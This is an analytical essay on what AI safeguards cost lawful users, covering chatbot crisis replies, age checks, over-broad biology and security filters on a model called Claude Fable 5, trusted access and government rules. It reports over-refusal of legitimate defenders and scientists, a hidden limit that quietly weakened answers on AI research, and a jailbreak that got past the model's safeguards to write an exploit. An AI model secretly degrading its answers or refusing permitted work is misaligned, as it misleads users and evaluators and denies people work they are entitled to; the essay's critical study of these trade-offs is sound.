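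GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, and did so 30 percentage points more often than Replika when users expressed inner distress. Replika tended instead to ask questions and offer company. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. Over that time, it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, and it more often set a boundary or referred them elsewhere when they expressed inner distress. The decline in questions is a fairly solid finding because the labelling software found about 80% of them, but the rise in boundaries and referrals is less certain because the software found only about a third of those replies.

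### What happens to the users

All these tests measure what a chatbot writes. None tracked whether people called a helpline, felt better a week later or hurt themselves. Chu and colleagues had participants' scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, but used them to sort people into groups. Repeating the questionnaires after the four weeks would have shown how people changed, though not whether the chatbot caused the change.

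Better answers probably help some people, but the Raine case shows why judging a chatbot by its answers is a poor substitute for measuring what happens to its users. If ChatGPT did direct Raine to seek help more than 100 times, a measure that counted crisis messages would have recorded more than 100 successes before his death. One death doesn't prove that such messages are useless.

A company could learn more by randomly assigning users in apparent crisis to one of two replies that clinicians consider safe. Half might get a helpline number, and the other half the number and an offer to help them plan what to say. The company could count how many people in each group open the helpline link, and helplines could ask callers where they found the number.

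Measuring suicide attempts would be harder because OpenAI can't see who later attempts suicide. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people whose conversations show suicidal intent attempt suicide within a month, and that a better reply would prevent a fifth of those attempts. A trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and ChatGPT has more than enough such users in a single week. Linking chats to medical records would provide the missing data, but it would intrude considerably on privacy, and researchers should do it only with people who agree.

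In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people in romantic relationships with chatbots, written before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The new model replaced GPT-4o, which many members preferred. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and another after it. Posts had slowly been getting more positive, but after the release they began to get more negative. The change was small. The new trend would lower the average score by about 0.03 points over 100 days, while the old one would have raised it by about 0.02.

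This is weak evidence that safeguards upset people. GPT-5 changed the chatbot's personality as well as its guardrails, and the researchers had no comparison forum. Reddit also limits how many posts researchers can download at once, so they collected the highest-rated posts and the newest ones. The earlier months may therefore contain a larger share of popular posts than the later months, which could have influenced the trend. And the tone of a forum isn't a measure of mental health, since someone who became less dependent on a chatbot might stop posting.

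App reviews have a similar limitation. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) analysed 210,840 reviews of Character.AI, about a quarter of which gave one or two stars. Unhappy users complained about censorship, content filters, advertisements, crashes and login problems. A smaller group warned that the app was addictive, especially for teenagers. The company was therefore criticised for both too much protection and too little, but reviews can't show which problem did more damage.

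### When a refusal may hurt

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a refusal can itself harm a person in distress, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". If someone confides in a chatbot that has seemed warm and attentive, and an automated message then ends the conversation, they may feel rejected or ashamed and be less willing to ask anyone else for help. Ni and Yang point out that in psychotherapy, a therapist who ends treatment without a transition has abandoned the client.

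This idea is plausible but so far untested. Ni and Yang describe their paper as conceptual, and their main example is one anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They don't estimate how often such harm occurs or how serious it is. Any estimate would also have to count the people a refusal helped, for example by keeping a method from them until the crisis passed.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. One person said that guardrails had taken away their "ability to self-manage", and another described a companion as "lobotomized". But few relationships ended. People reworded their messages or moved their companion to another company's model, and some praised Grok for having fewer guardrails. The safeguards may have left these users with less protection. Others liked the change, including one who was glad that the companion was no longer "mindlessly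 sycophantic". The researchers recruited from companion communities, so they would have missed most people who gave up their companion and felt better for it.

Ni and Yang propose a gentler kind of refusal. The chatbot would explain its limits before a crisis, acknowledge the person's distress, say plainly which subject it can't discuss, and offer at least two options, such as a calming exercise or help with a message to a friend. It would continue the conversation while still withholding information about suicide methods. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that early intervention reduced risky behaviour by chatbots, which lends the proposal some support.

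A gentle refusal is risky because it keeps people talking, and OpenAI says its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability in a test of difficult long conversations. That makes continuing the conversation safer than it was, but even one failure in 20 would be serious with a suicidal user. A chatbot that keeps talking should therefore keep steering the person towards someone who can come to the house.

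### How far impaired judgement justifies a restriction

Soft paternalism, which restricts only choices that are not voluntary enough, strongly supports intervening in an acute suicidal crisis. Panic or despair may be distorting the person's judgement, and a mistaken intervention is usually much less harmful than a death.

Feinberg would allow a chatbot to check whether a user's choice is voluntary, and it can often start by asking how the person is and whether they are safe. By this standard, GPT-4.1 got worse if it asked distressed users fewer questions as the weeks went by, unless it already had enough information to show that they needed a referral.

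A calm adult may ask about suicide for ordinary reasons. A widow may want to understand why her husband killed himself, and a man with a terminal illness may want to know where assisted dying is legal. Nothing about these questions suggests impaired judgement, so soft paternalism gives no reason to refuse them. Giving them a helpline number instead of an answer would treat an ordinary question as a symptom. FIRE's argument that adults are entitled to hear upsetting things is strongest in these cases.

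A request for a method is harder to handle, because a calm adult and a person in crisis can write the same sentence. If the chatbot refuses both, it restricts the calm adult to protect the person in crisis. Critics will say this achieves little because the information is available elsewhere. Defenders can point to barriers on bridges, which seem to save lives partly because many people who are stopped do not kill themselves elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, since opening a search engine takes less effort than travelling to another bridge. But a chatbot can encourage someone, answer their doubts and tailor a method to their circumstances, which a web page can't.

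Refusing only to give methods or encouragement is therefore easier to defend than refusing to discuss suicide at all. It restricts a calm adult only slightly and might matter a great deal to someone else. Mill's followers might still object, but Arneson's willingness to accept a slight intrusion seems more reasonable here.

Soft paternalism would apply to adults who want a companion bot if they misunderstood what it is. Some may, but one of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed knew that her companion was "not human" and "doesn't love me back", so the company had no factual mistake to correct. Six of the 13 people interviewed described past trauma, and eight said they were neurodivergent. If a company treated trauma or neurodivergence as proof of impaired judgement, it would take the choice away from many competent adults, some of whom said the relationship had helped them.

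Dependence is a better reason to step in. OpenAI's guidelines address attachment that comes at the expense of a person's real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone who keeps cancelling plans with friends to talk to a chatbot, and regrets it each time, may not be choosing very freely. That justifies asking about it, suggesting a break and offering limits the user can set in advance, but not ending romantic conversations for every adult, including those content with them.

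A company doesn't have to offer romance. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI abandoned a planned "adult mode" in March 2026, partly because of concerns such as emotional over-attachment. Other restrictions target the company's conduct rather than the user's choice. The state attorneys general allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. If they are right, a rule against these tactics would protect users from manipulation, which is much easier to defend than protecting them from a relationship they want.

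Age checks meant to protect minors also misclassify some adults, who must then prove their age. Suppose a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would give a stricter version of the service to 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and miss 1 million minors. If the company adjusted the software to catch 98% of minors and it then misjudged 15% of adults, more adults (13.5 million) than minors (9.8 million) would get the stricter version.

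An adult mistaken for a minor can usually correct the error by showing an identity document or taking a selfie. The company is asking adults to accept this inconvenience to protect children, as a shop does when it checks the age of people buying alcohol. Arguments about impaired judgement don't apply, because the check isn't meant to protect the adults themselves. Whether it is fair depends on how much it protects children and how much it inconveniences adults.

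Age checks put privacy at greater risk when people use a chatbot than when they buy a bottle of wine, because the chatbot company may be able to connect a person's identity with their most private conversations. People who want to talk about suicidal thoughts may be among those most reluctant to identify themselves. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out who is a child. A stricter age check might address the second complaint, but only by collecting more personal information.

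Teenagers can also avoid a check by borrowing a parent's account or using another chatbot, much as many adults got around the age checks on pornography sites. A company can reduce the burden of age checks on adults by making the unverified version good enough for most of them. Protections such as crisis support and a refusal to give suicide methods could apply to everyone, and only people who wanted a romantic companion or sexual content would need to prove their age.

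## What safeguards cost lawful users

Age checks inconvenience adults whom software mistakes for minors. Filters on biology and hacking mostly inconvenience people whose work looks like an attacker's, including some who have the most use for a strong model. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic knowingly launched with overly broad filters. Outside testers recorded the effects, and the company then loosened the filters in stages.

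### What an average over sessions hides

At launch in June 2026, Fable 5's filters sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a week, and the filters interrupt 400 of those 10,000 sessions, or 4%. That 4% average could mean that everyone loses one session every two and a half weeks, which few people would mind. It could also mean that 40 biologists lose all of their sessions every week while the other 960 people lose none.

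Independent tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, suggest that Fable was closer to the second case. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis, another tester, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. The fallback rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks.

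Vals AI scored Fable in two ways. In one, Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable refused. In the other, every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The filters barely changed the overall score, but on GPQA Diamond they moved Fable from second place to 94th. The gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least that share of the questions. These are exam questions, so presumably nearly all of the refusals were false positives.

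How users reach the model determines which score is closer to their experience. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus took over automatically. Developers who had built Fable into their own software got only a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback. A laboratory with its own Fable-based tool could therefore have had performance close to the 55.56% score without knowing that a better option was available.

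With the fallback on, lawful users lose the difference in quality between the two models. That difference is small for exam questions, as the 93.18% shows, but it may be larger for long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus, sometimes partway through. The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

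Researchers noticed the false positives at once. Agents' Last Exam found that the filters labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Clinicians were affected as well. When Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, it said that users should see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results or symptoms, and that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

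### Refusals of defensive security work

Security workers had the same trouble before Fable existed. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real requests from a US competition. In the competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake.

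AI models refused 12.2% of the requests outright and answered some others too vaguely to be useful. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack and zero for requests about reading system logs. The best predictor of a refusal was whether the request contained words that attackers also use, and explaining the defensive purpose did not remove the effect.

Models refused defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised to do the work. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. There is good reason to give the claim little weight, because a model can't check it and an attacker can make it too. But counting it against the user makes sense only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. That is possible, since someone trying to get past a filter has a motive to invent credentials, but the study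 included no attackers, so its results can't show whether it is true.

Researchers have measured over-refusal, a system's tendency to refuse requests it should answer, since at least 2023. Early benchmarks such as XSTest used harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. These tests suited chatbots that refused requests because of single words. They are less useful for a filter like Fable's, because a virologist's question really is dual-use, and a model could answer every question about Python and still refuse the virologist's. Campbell's approach of collecting real requests from the people affected is better, although the requests came from students in a competition, who are not typical security staff, and the results predate Fable.

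The Vals AI ranking allows a rough comparison across companies. With refusals counted as failures, Fable dropped below about 90 other entries on GPQA Diamond, so those models must have answered many questions that Fable's filters blocked. Many of them were weaker and needed less protection, so the ranking doesn't show that their makers balanced safety and usefulness better. A fair comparison would give each company's best model the same requests from defenders and biologists. It would also include harmful requests, because otherwise a model that refused nothing would win.

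### The hidden limits on AI research

According to a paragraph in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about its safety tests, one safeguard would weaken the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users were told when the other filters had switched them to a weaker model, but this safeguard was "not visible to the user". Goldman reports that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

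That is 300 requests in a million. If people who build large models sent 1,000 of the million, including all 300 of those, the limits would affect 30% of their requests. So here too, the limits could heavily burden a few people even though the average effect is tiny.

The secrecy caused most of the anger. An engineer who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may believe it, spend a week of expensive computing time on a poor suggestion, and end up worse off than without Fable. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for AI research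 while hindering everyone else. His objection is about competition and would also apply to an openly announced limit.

Outside evaluators also need to know which system produced the answers to interpret a test score. Vals AI could calculate two scores for Fable because it could see the refusals. If a safeguard quietly makes answers worse, evaluators can't tell whether a low score on AI engineering comes from a weak model or from a strong model with a safeguard running. Someone using the public model to estimate how much AI could speed up AI research would then underestimate the danger. Even the visible fallbacks took some work to find, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded them in a separate log instead of in the answer.

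One argument for weakening answers secretly is that people trying to get around a limit can learn from each refusal, but not from a weakened answer they take for the model's best. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggested that wrong answers about biology might deter people better than refusals. In both cases, honest users flagged by mistake also get weakened or wrong answers, and they don't complain because they don't know it has happened. The company then loses the complaints that would help it find its false positives.

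Anthropic reversed course on 10 June, the day after the launch, and made the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. The change fixed the problem for testers and for engineers who might have relied on a weakened answer, but not for people who object to any limit on AI research.

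### What the August revision shows about the launch filter

On 7 August, Anthropic reported a fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks. To achieve this, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked and went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback model used at launch. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

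If 85 of every 100 launch fallbacks no longer occur, Anthropic now thinks Fable can safely answer most of the requests the first filter caught. The company describes these requests as a safety margin, meaning that they were very likely harmless but the classifier blocked them anyway in case they were not.

In September, however, Anthropic described the same improvement as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the figure covers only those requests, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less, and a working biologist may have noticed little change.

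It is harder to say whether the revision reduced protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" does not specify a rate. A company can lower false positives without reducing protection by making its classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It can also lower them by making the classifier less cautious, which reduces protection. Anthropic's description suggests that it mostly did the first, but retraining can do both at once.

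An invented example shows why the miss rate matters. At launch, a filter blocks 99 of 100 dangerous requests and 2,000 harmless ones. After a revision, it blocks 97 of the dangerous requests and 218 harmless ones, so total blocks fall by 85%. The original filter caught two more dangerous requests but blocked 1,782 more harmless ones, or 891 for each extra dangerous request. If blocking a harmless request costs $5, the original filter was worth keeping only if each extra dangerous request it caught would have done more than $4,455 of expected harm, after allowing for people who would have found a substitute. If the revised filter still blocks 99 dangerous requests, the original filter's extra blocks had no benefit. Outsiders would need the number of misses before and after the revision to know which case is closer to the truth.

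Anthropic had planned from the start to narrow the launch filter, so the revision doesn't prove that the filter was a mistake. It does show that the filter's breadth was temporary and due to the state of the classifier in June, not to anything permanent about biology. Users put up with the broad filter for about 40 days, not counting the time the government's order kept Fable offline.

### The filters on Fable 5.1 and 5.2

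Change was less steady in cybersecurity. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind the government's order in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That rate is reassuring about attackers who use the technique, but it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

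Anthropic loosened its safeguards in September with Fable 5.1, and said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let Fable look for flaws in software, though not write attacks that exploit them. Security teams benefit whatever the cause, but because the rules now allow some work they used to forbid, fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean the classifier has become more accurate.

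Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

| Release | Reported change | What Fable still passes to an Opus model |
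|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Most biology and chemistry; a broad range of security work |
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per Claude Code session | Life-science research; testing networks by attacking them; writing exploits; scanning compiled programs for flaws |
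| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | High-risk security tasks such as network testing and writing exploits; most biology research |

Multiplying these percentages together would put cybersecurity blocks now at 16% of their original level and biology blocks at 9%. These are only rough estimates, because Anthropic measured different products and perhaps different kinds of request. The three November figures are consistent only if about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, assuming there were no other categories. So by then, security workers, or programmers whose work resembles theirs, were probably being blocked far more often than biologists, though some biologists may have stopped asking.

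Benchmarks that compare Fable with Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, show some of the performance that lawful users still lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so Fable lost about one success in twelve to the safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards now have very little effect on most scientists' work. But an average over scientists can mislead in the same way as an average over sessions, because a physicist may never encounter a filter while a virologist still gets an Opus model for nearly all important work.

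### Whether a strict filter is a cost or a gain

All of these costs are measured against Fable with no filters. But Anthropic says the alternative to the broad biology filter was to hold the model back until the safeguards were better, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fable is worth $10 a day more than Opus to each of 1,000 users, 50 of whom are biologists. For 60 days, a strict filter sends all the biologists' requests to Opus. Compared with an unfiltered release, the filter costs the biologists $30,000. Compared with not releasing Fable during those 60 days, it costs nobody anything, and the other 950 users gain $570,000. The two sides could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the filter was a burden, because they could be comparing it with different alternatives.

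Anthropic's baseline was realistic in June because it had already held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The biologists also kept the access they already had. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong commentary, notes that Fable was an additional option and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before.

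But a company that chooses its own baseline can make almost any restriction look generous by saying it would otherwise have released nothing. That claim is more credible from a company that has withheld models before, as Anthropic has. It also matters how long Anthropic would have withheld Fable 5. If the delay would have lasted weeks or months, "no release" is the right comparison only for that period. By the autumn, the right comparison was with the best filter Anthropic could have built by then. The August revision counts in the company's favour because it arrived about as quickly as Anthropic had implied it would. Blocks that remain in December need a justification other than that Fable 5 might not have been released in June.

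Safeguards can leave some lawful users worse off than if the model had never been released. Fable's hidden limits could do this to an engineer. A small drug company may also fall behind if a large competitor gets the unfiltered model and it doesn't, even though its own tools are no worse than last year. But an unfiltered release would also harm people if the model helped an attacker, so free access is not simply the best case for users.

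### Trusted access as a remedy

Trusted access programmes are meant to remove the burden on the lawful users whom safeguards hinder most. They also solve the problem in Scale's study, where defenders could only type that they were authorised. Campbell argues that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the system, not as a sentence in the request. A company that has checked a hospital's security team can record this on the team's account, which an attacker can't do by typing.

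Anthropic's cybersecurity and life-science programmes give approved users a version of the model with looser safeguards only in their own field, so an approved biologist still faces the usual restrictions on hacking. Access to Mythos is mainly for organisations. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to notify people if their organisation may be eligible. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad. OpenAI's programme for life-science research is similarly narrow.

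Biologists got access slowly. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join within weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported on 27 August, 11 weeks after the launch, that the company had enrolled its first participants. It also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists who took one would still be limited to Opus models. Wider enrolment had still not begun in September. Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 when it came out in November, five months after Fable 5. Some delay is reasonable when a company has to check who people are and what they want the model for. But Fable 5.1 had replaced Fable 5 after about three months, so a researcher who got access only in November had missed the entire time Fable 5 was the newest model.

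Safeguards can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos models for 30 days by default. It promises not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Even so, a drug company's questions can reveal a compound it hasn't patented, and a security firm's can reveal a client's unpatched server. The research firm Forrester warns in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely related. The ordinary version of Fable 5 had the same 30-day rule. Because of it, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model.

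Anthropic has since designed a system in which business customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure. Automatic monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic was still rolling the system out in the autumn, and some eligible customers could avoid retention altogether in the meantime. The system looks like a good solution for a bank or a large drug company, but not for an individual with an ordinary subscription, who has no cloud infrastructure to store the data on.

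Companies can't stop monitoring users they have vetted, because credentials don't guarantee good intentions. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This doesn't prove that anyone was planning a weapon, but it is a reason not to treat a doctorate or a university address as enough. The senior biodefence researcher who probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks would have passed most such checks. Relying more on monitoring after users join puts a greater burden on the honest users, who make up nearly all of a programme's members.

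Trusted access is most likely to leave out independent researchers, students, small firms with no one to handle an application, and organisations in countries the programme hasn't reached. Many others will never apply because they need access too rarely. If access would save a hospital pharmacist ten minutes a month on a toxicology question, a three-hour application would take 18 months to make up for itself. Thousands of people in that position could together lose more than a few hundred specialists do. Trusted access doesn't help them, so they depend on Anthropic making the public filter more precise.

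A company can also vet the task instead of the person. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's business customers, even those outside the cybersecurity programme, can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. These customers get much of what a defender wants from the model without being able to ask it for anything they like. A customer might still misuse the product by scanning public code that belongs to someone else, and it doesn't help a security team that needs to investigate a break-in. A similar product for virologists would be harder to build, because Claude Security can suggest a patch, which mostly helps defenders, but a useful answer to a virologist might be the design of a modified virus, which could itself be dangerous.

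## Laws and licences: their effects, and who must prove the case

A customer who dislikes one company's filters can use another company's model, but a law applies to every company it covers, so both lawful users and wrongdoers find it harder to avoid. This makes the benefits of a good rule and the harm from a bad one greater than those of a single company's filter. As with a filter, the questions are whether a rule reduces harm and how much it burdens lawful users, but most current AI rules are too new for anyone to have answered them properly.

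### What the current rules require

In the United States, most new rules for chatbots come from the states. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, counts about 100 bills in 34 states this year, 16 of which became law. Many copy a 2025 California law that requires companies running companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When the user is a minor, the companies must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human, suggest a break every three hours and block sexually explicit material.

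These provisions are based on different ideas about what goes wrong. A notice that the chatbot isn't human helps only people who have forgotten this, and at least one of the users Lee and colleagues interviewed had not. A break reminder helps if people stop and don't come straight back, and a crisis referral helps if they call.

JCOTS describes these measures as "untested policy solutions", which still seems fair, and doubts that states can enforce them well. The long lists of exemptions may cover mainstream chatbots, phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and attorneys general have few staff to spare. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for the California bill after legislators exempted smart speakers and video games at the industry's request.

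The laws will be hard to test even where states enforce them. Researchers can normally compare states whose laws start on different dates, as they did with age checks for pornography. But if a company responds to California's law by adding break reminders everywhere, the comparison states get them too. The effect may also be too small to detect. Suppose the 16 states together have 160,000 emergency visits for teenage self-harm a year, chatbots contribute to 1% of them, and the laws prevent a fifth of those. That would be 320 fewer visits, and chance alone would change the total by more than that in over half of all years.

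The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, where a faulty system can wrong someone who never chose to use it. Companies will have to manage the risks, keep records and let a human oversee the system. But the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties can't have reduced much harm yet, except where companies have prepared early. The delay gives regulators time to record how often such systems make mistakes now, which they will need to know to measure any improvement later.

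The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

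The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even a thorough audit might not show whether people go elsewhere when a filter blocks them.

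### Where researchers have measured a rule's effects

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, which created an early natural experiment. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose.

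In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, the same economists found that experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks during the ban, while less experienced ones briefly did more and better work. So the ban hurt some people, probably only for a short time, and may have helped others. Neither study measured privacy, which was the reason for the ban. When OpenAI restored its service, it added an age question, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of one's data. Those changes may have done more good than the four weeks offline did harm.

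Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, under its Online Safety Act. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, found that British visits to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks, but that count would have left out Britons using VPNs. Brown and colleagues found widespread evasion in an American panel, but the panel included only adults, and the laws are meant to protect children. Researchers have therefore learned much more about how adults avoid age checks than about whether children are better off. The evidence on laws against sexual deepfakes is similarly incomplete.

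In all these cases the burdens and the evasion were easier to measure than the benefits. A programmer's lost output shows up within days, but a child's wellbeing may take years to change and has many other causes. People who judge the rules only by what researchers have measured so far will tend to underrate them.

### The 19 days without Fable

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 is the most drastic step a government has taken against a leading AI model. It applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut out everyone. The government cited security concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

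According to Anthropic's more specific account, officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

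If that is right, those particular answers added almost no risk. Anthropic badly wanted its product back, so an independent repeat of the tests would be more convincing. The results also don't rule out that the same technique could have unlocked more harmful answers, though Anthropic says it exposed none of the model's unique hacking skills.

When Fable returned on 1 July, its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought both were extraordinarily strong. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that nobody outside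 knew which changes had persuaded officials to lift the order, so the public can't tell whether the government would have let Fable return without the extra false positives.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since Haiku could write the same exploit. With an agreed scale, officials and the company could have argued about that score before anyone lost access.

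The 19-day shutdown could provide almost no evidence about harm. Fable had been public for only three days, too short a period for a useful comparison. If there were 1,000 serious break-ins a month worldwide, there would be about 630 in 19 days, and chance could easily move that number by 50 either way. If the shutdown prevented 2% of them, or about 13, the drop would be too small to detect. Victims often discover break-ins weeks later, and attackers still had every other model.

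The shutdown could reveal more about the burden on users, because they all lost Fable on the same day for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers could compare programmers who had adopted it with similar ones who hadn't, much as Kreitmeir and Raschky did in Italy. But few people can have come to depend on a model in three days, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. A study would therefore understate the burden of withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year. It would also miss businesses that decided not to build on a model that might suddenly be withdrawn.

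### A licence without published rules

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order on AI security. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a president couldn't have created them unless an existing or new law authorised them.

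The government's later actions looked much like licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is progressive, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, had already called the system a de facto preapproval regime in June.

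The government finished the framework in August and refused to publish it. On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that the public still didn't know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether a company can also share its model with other governments.

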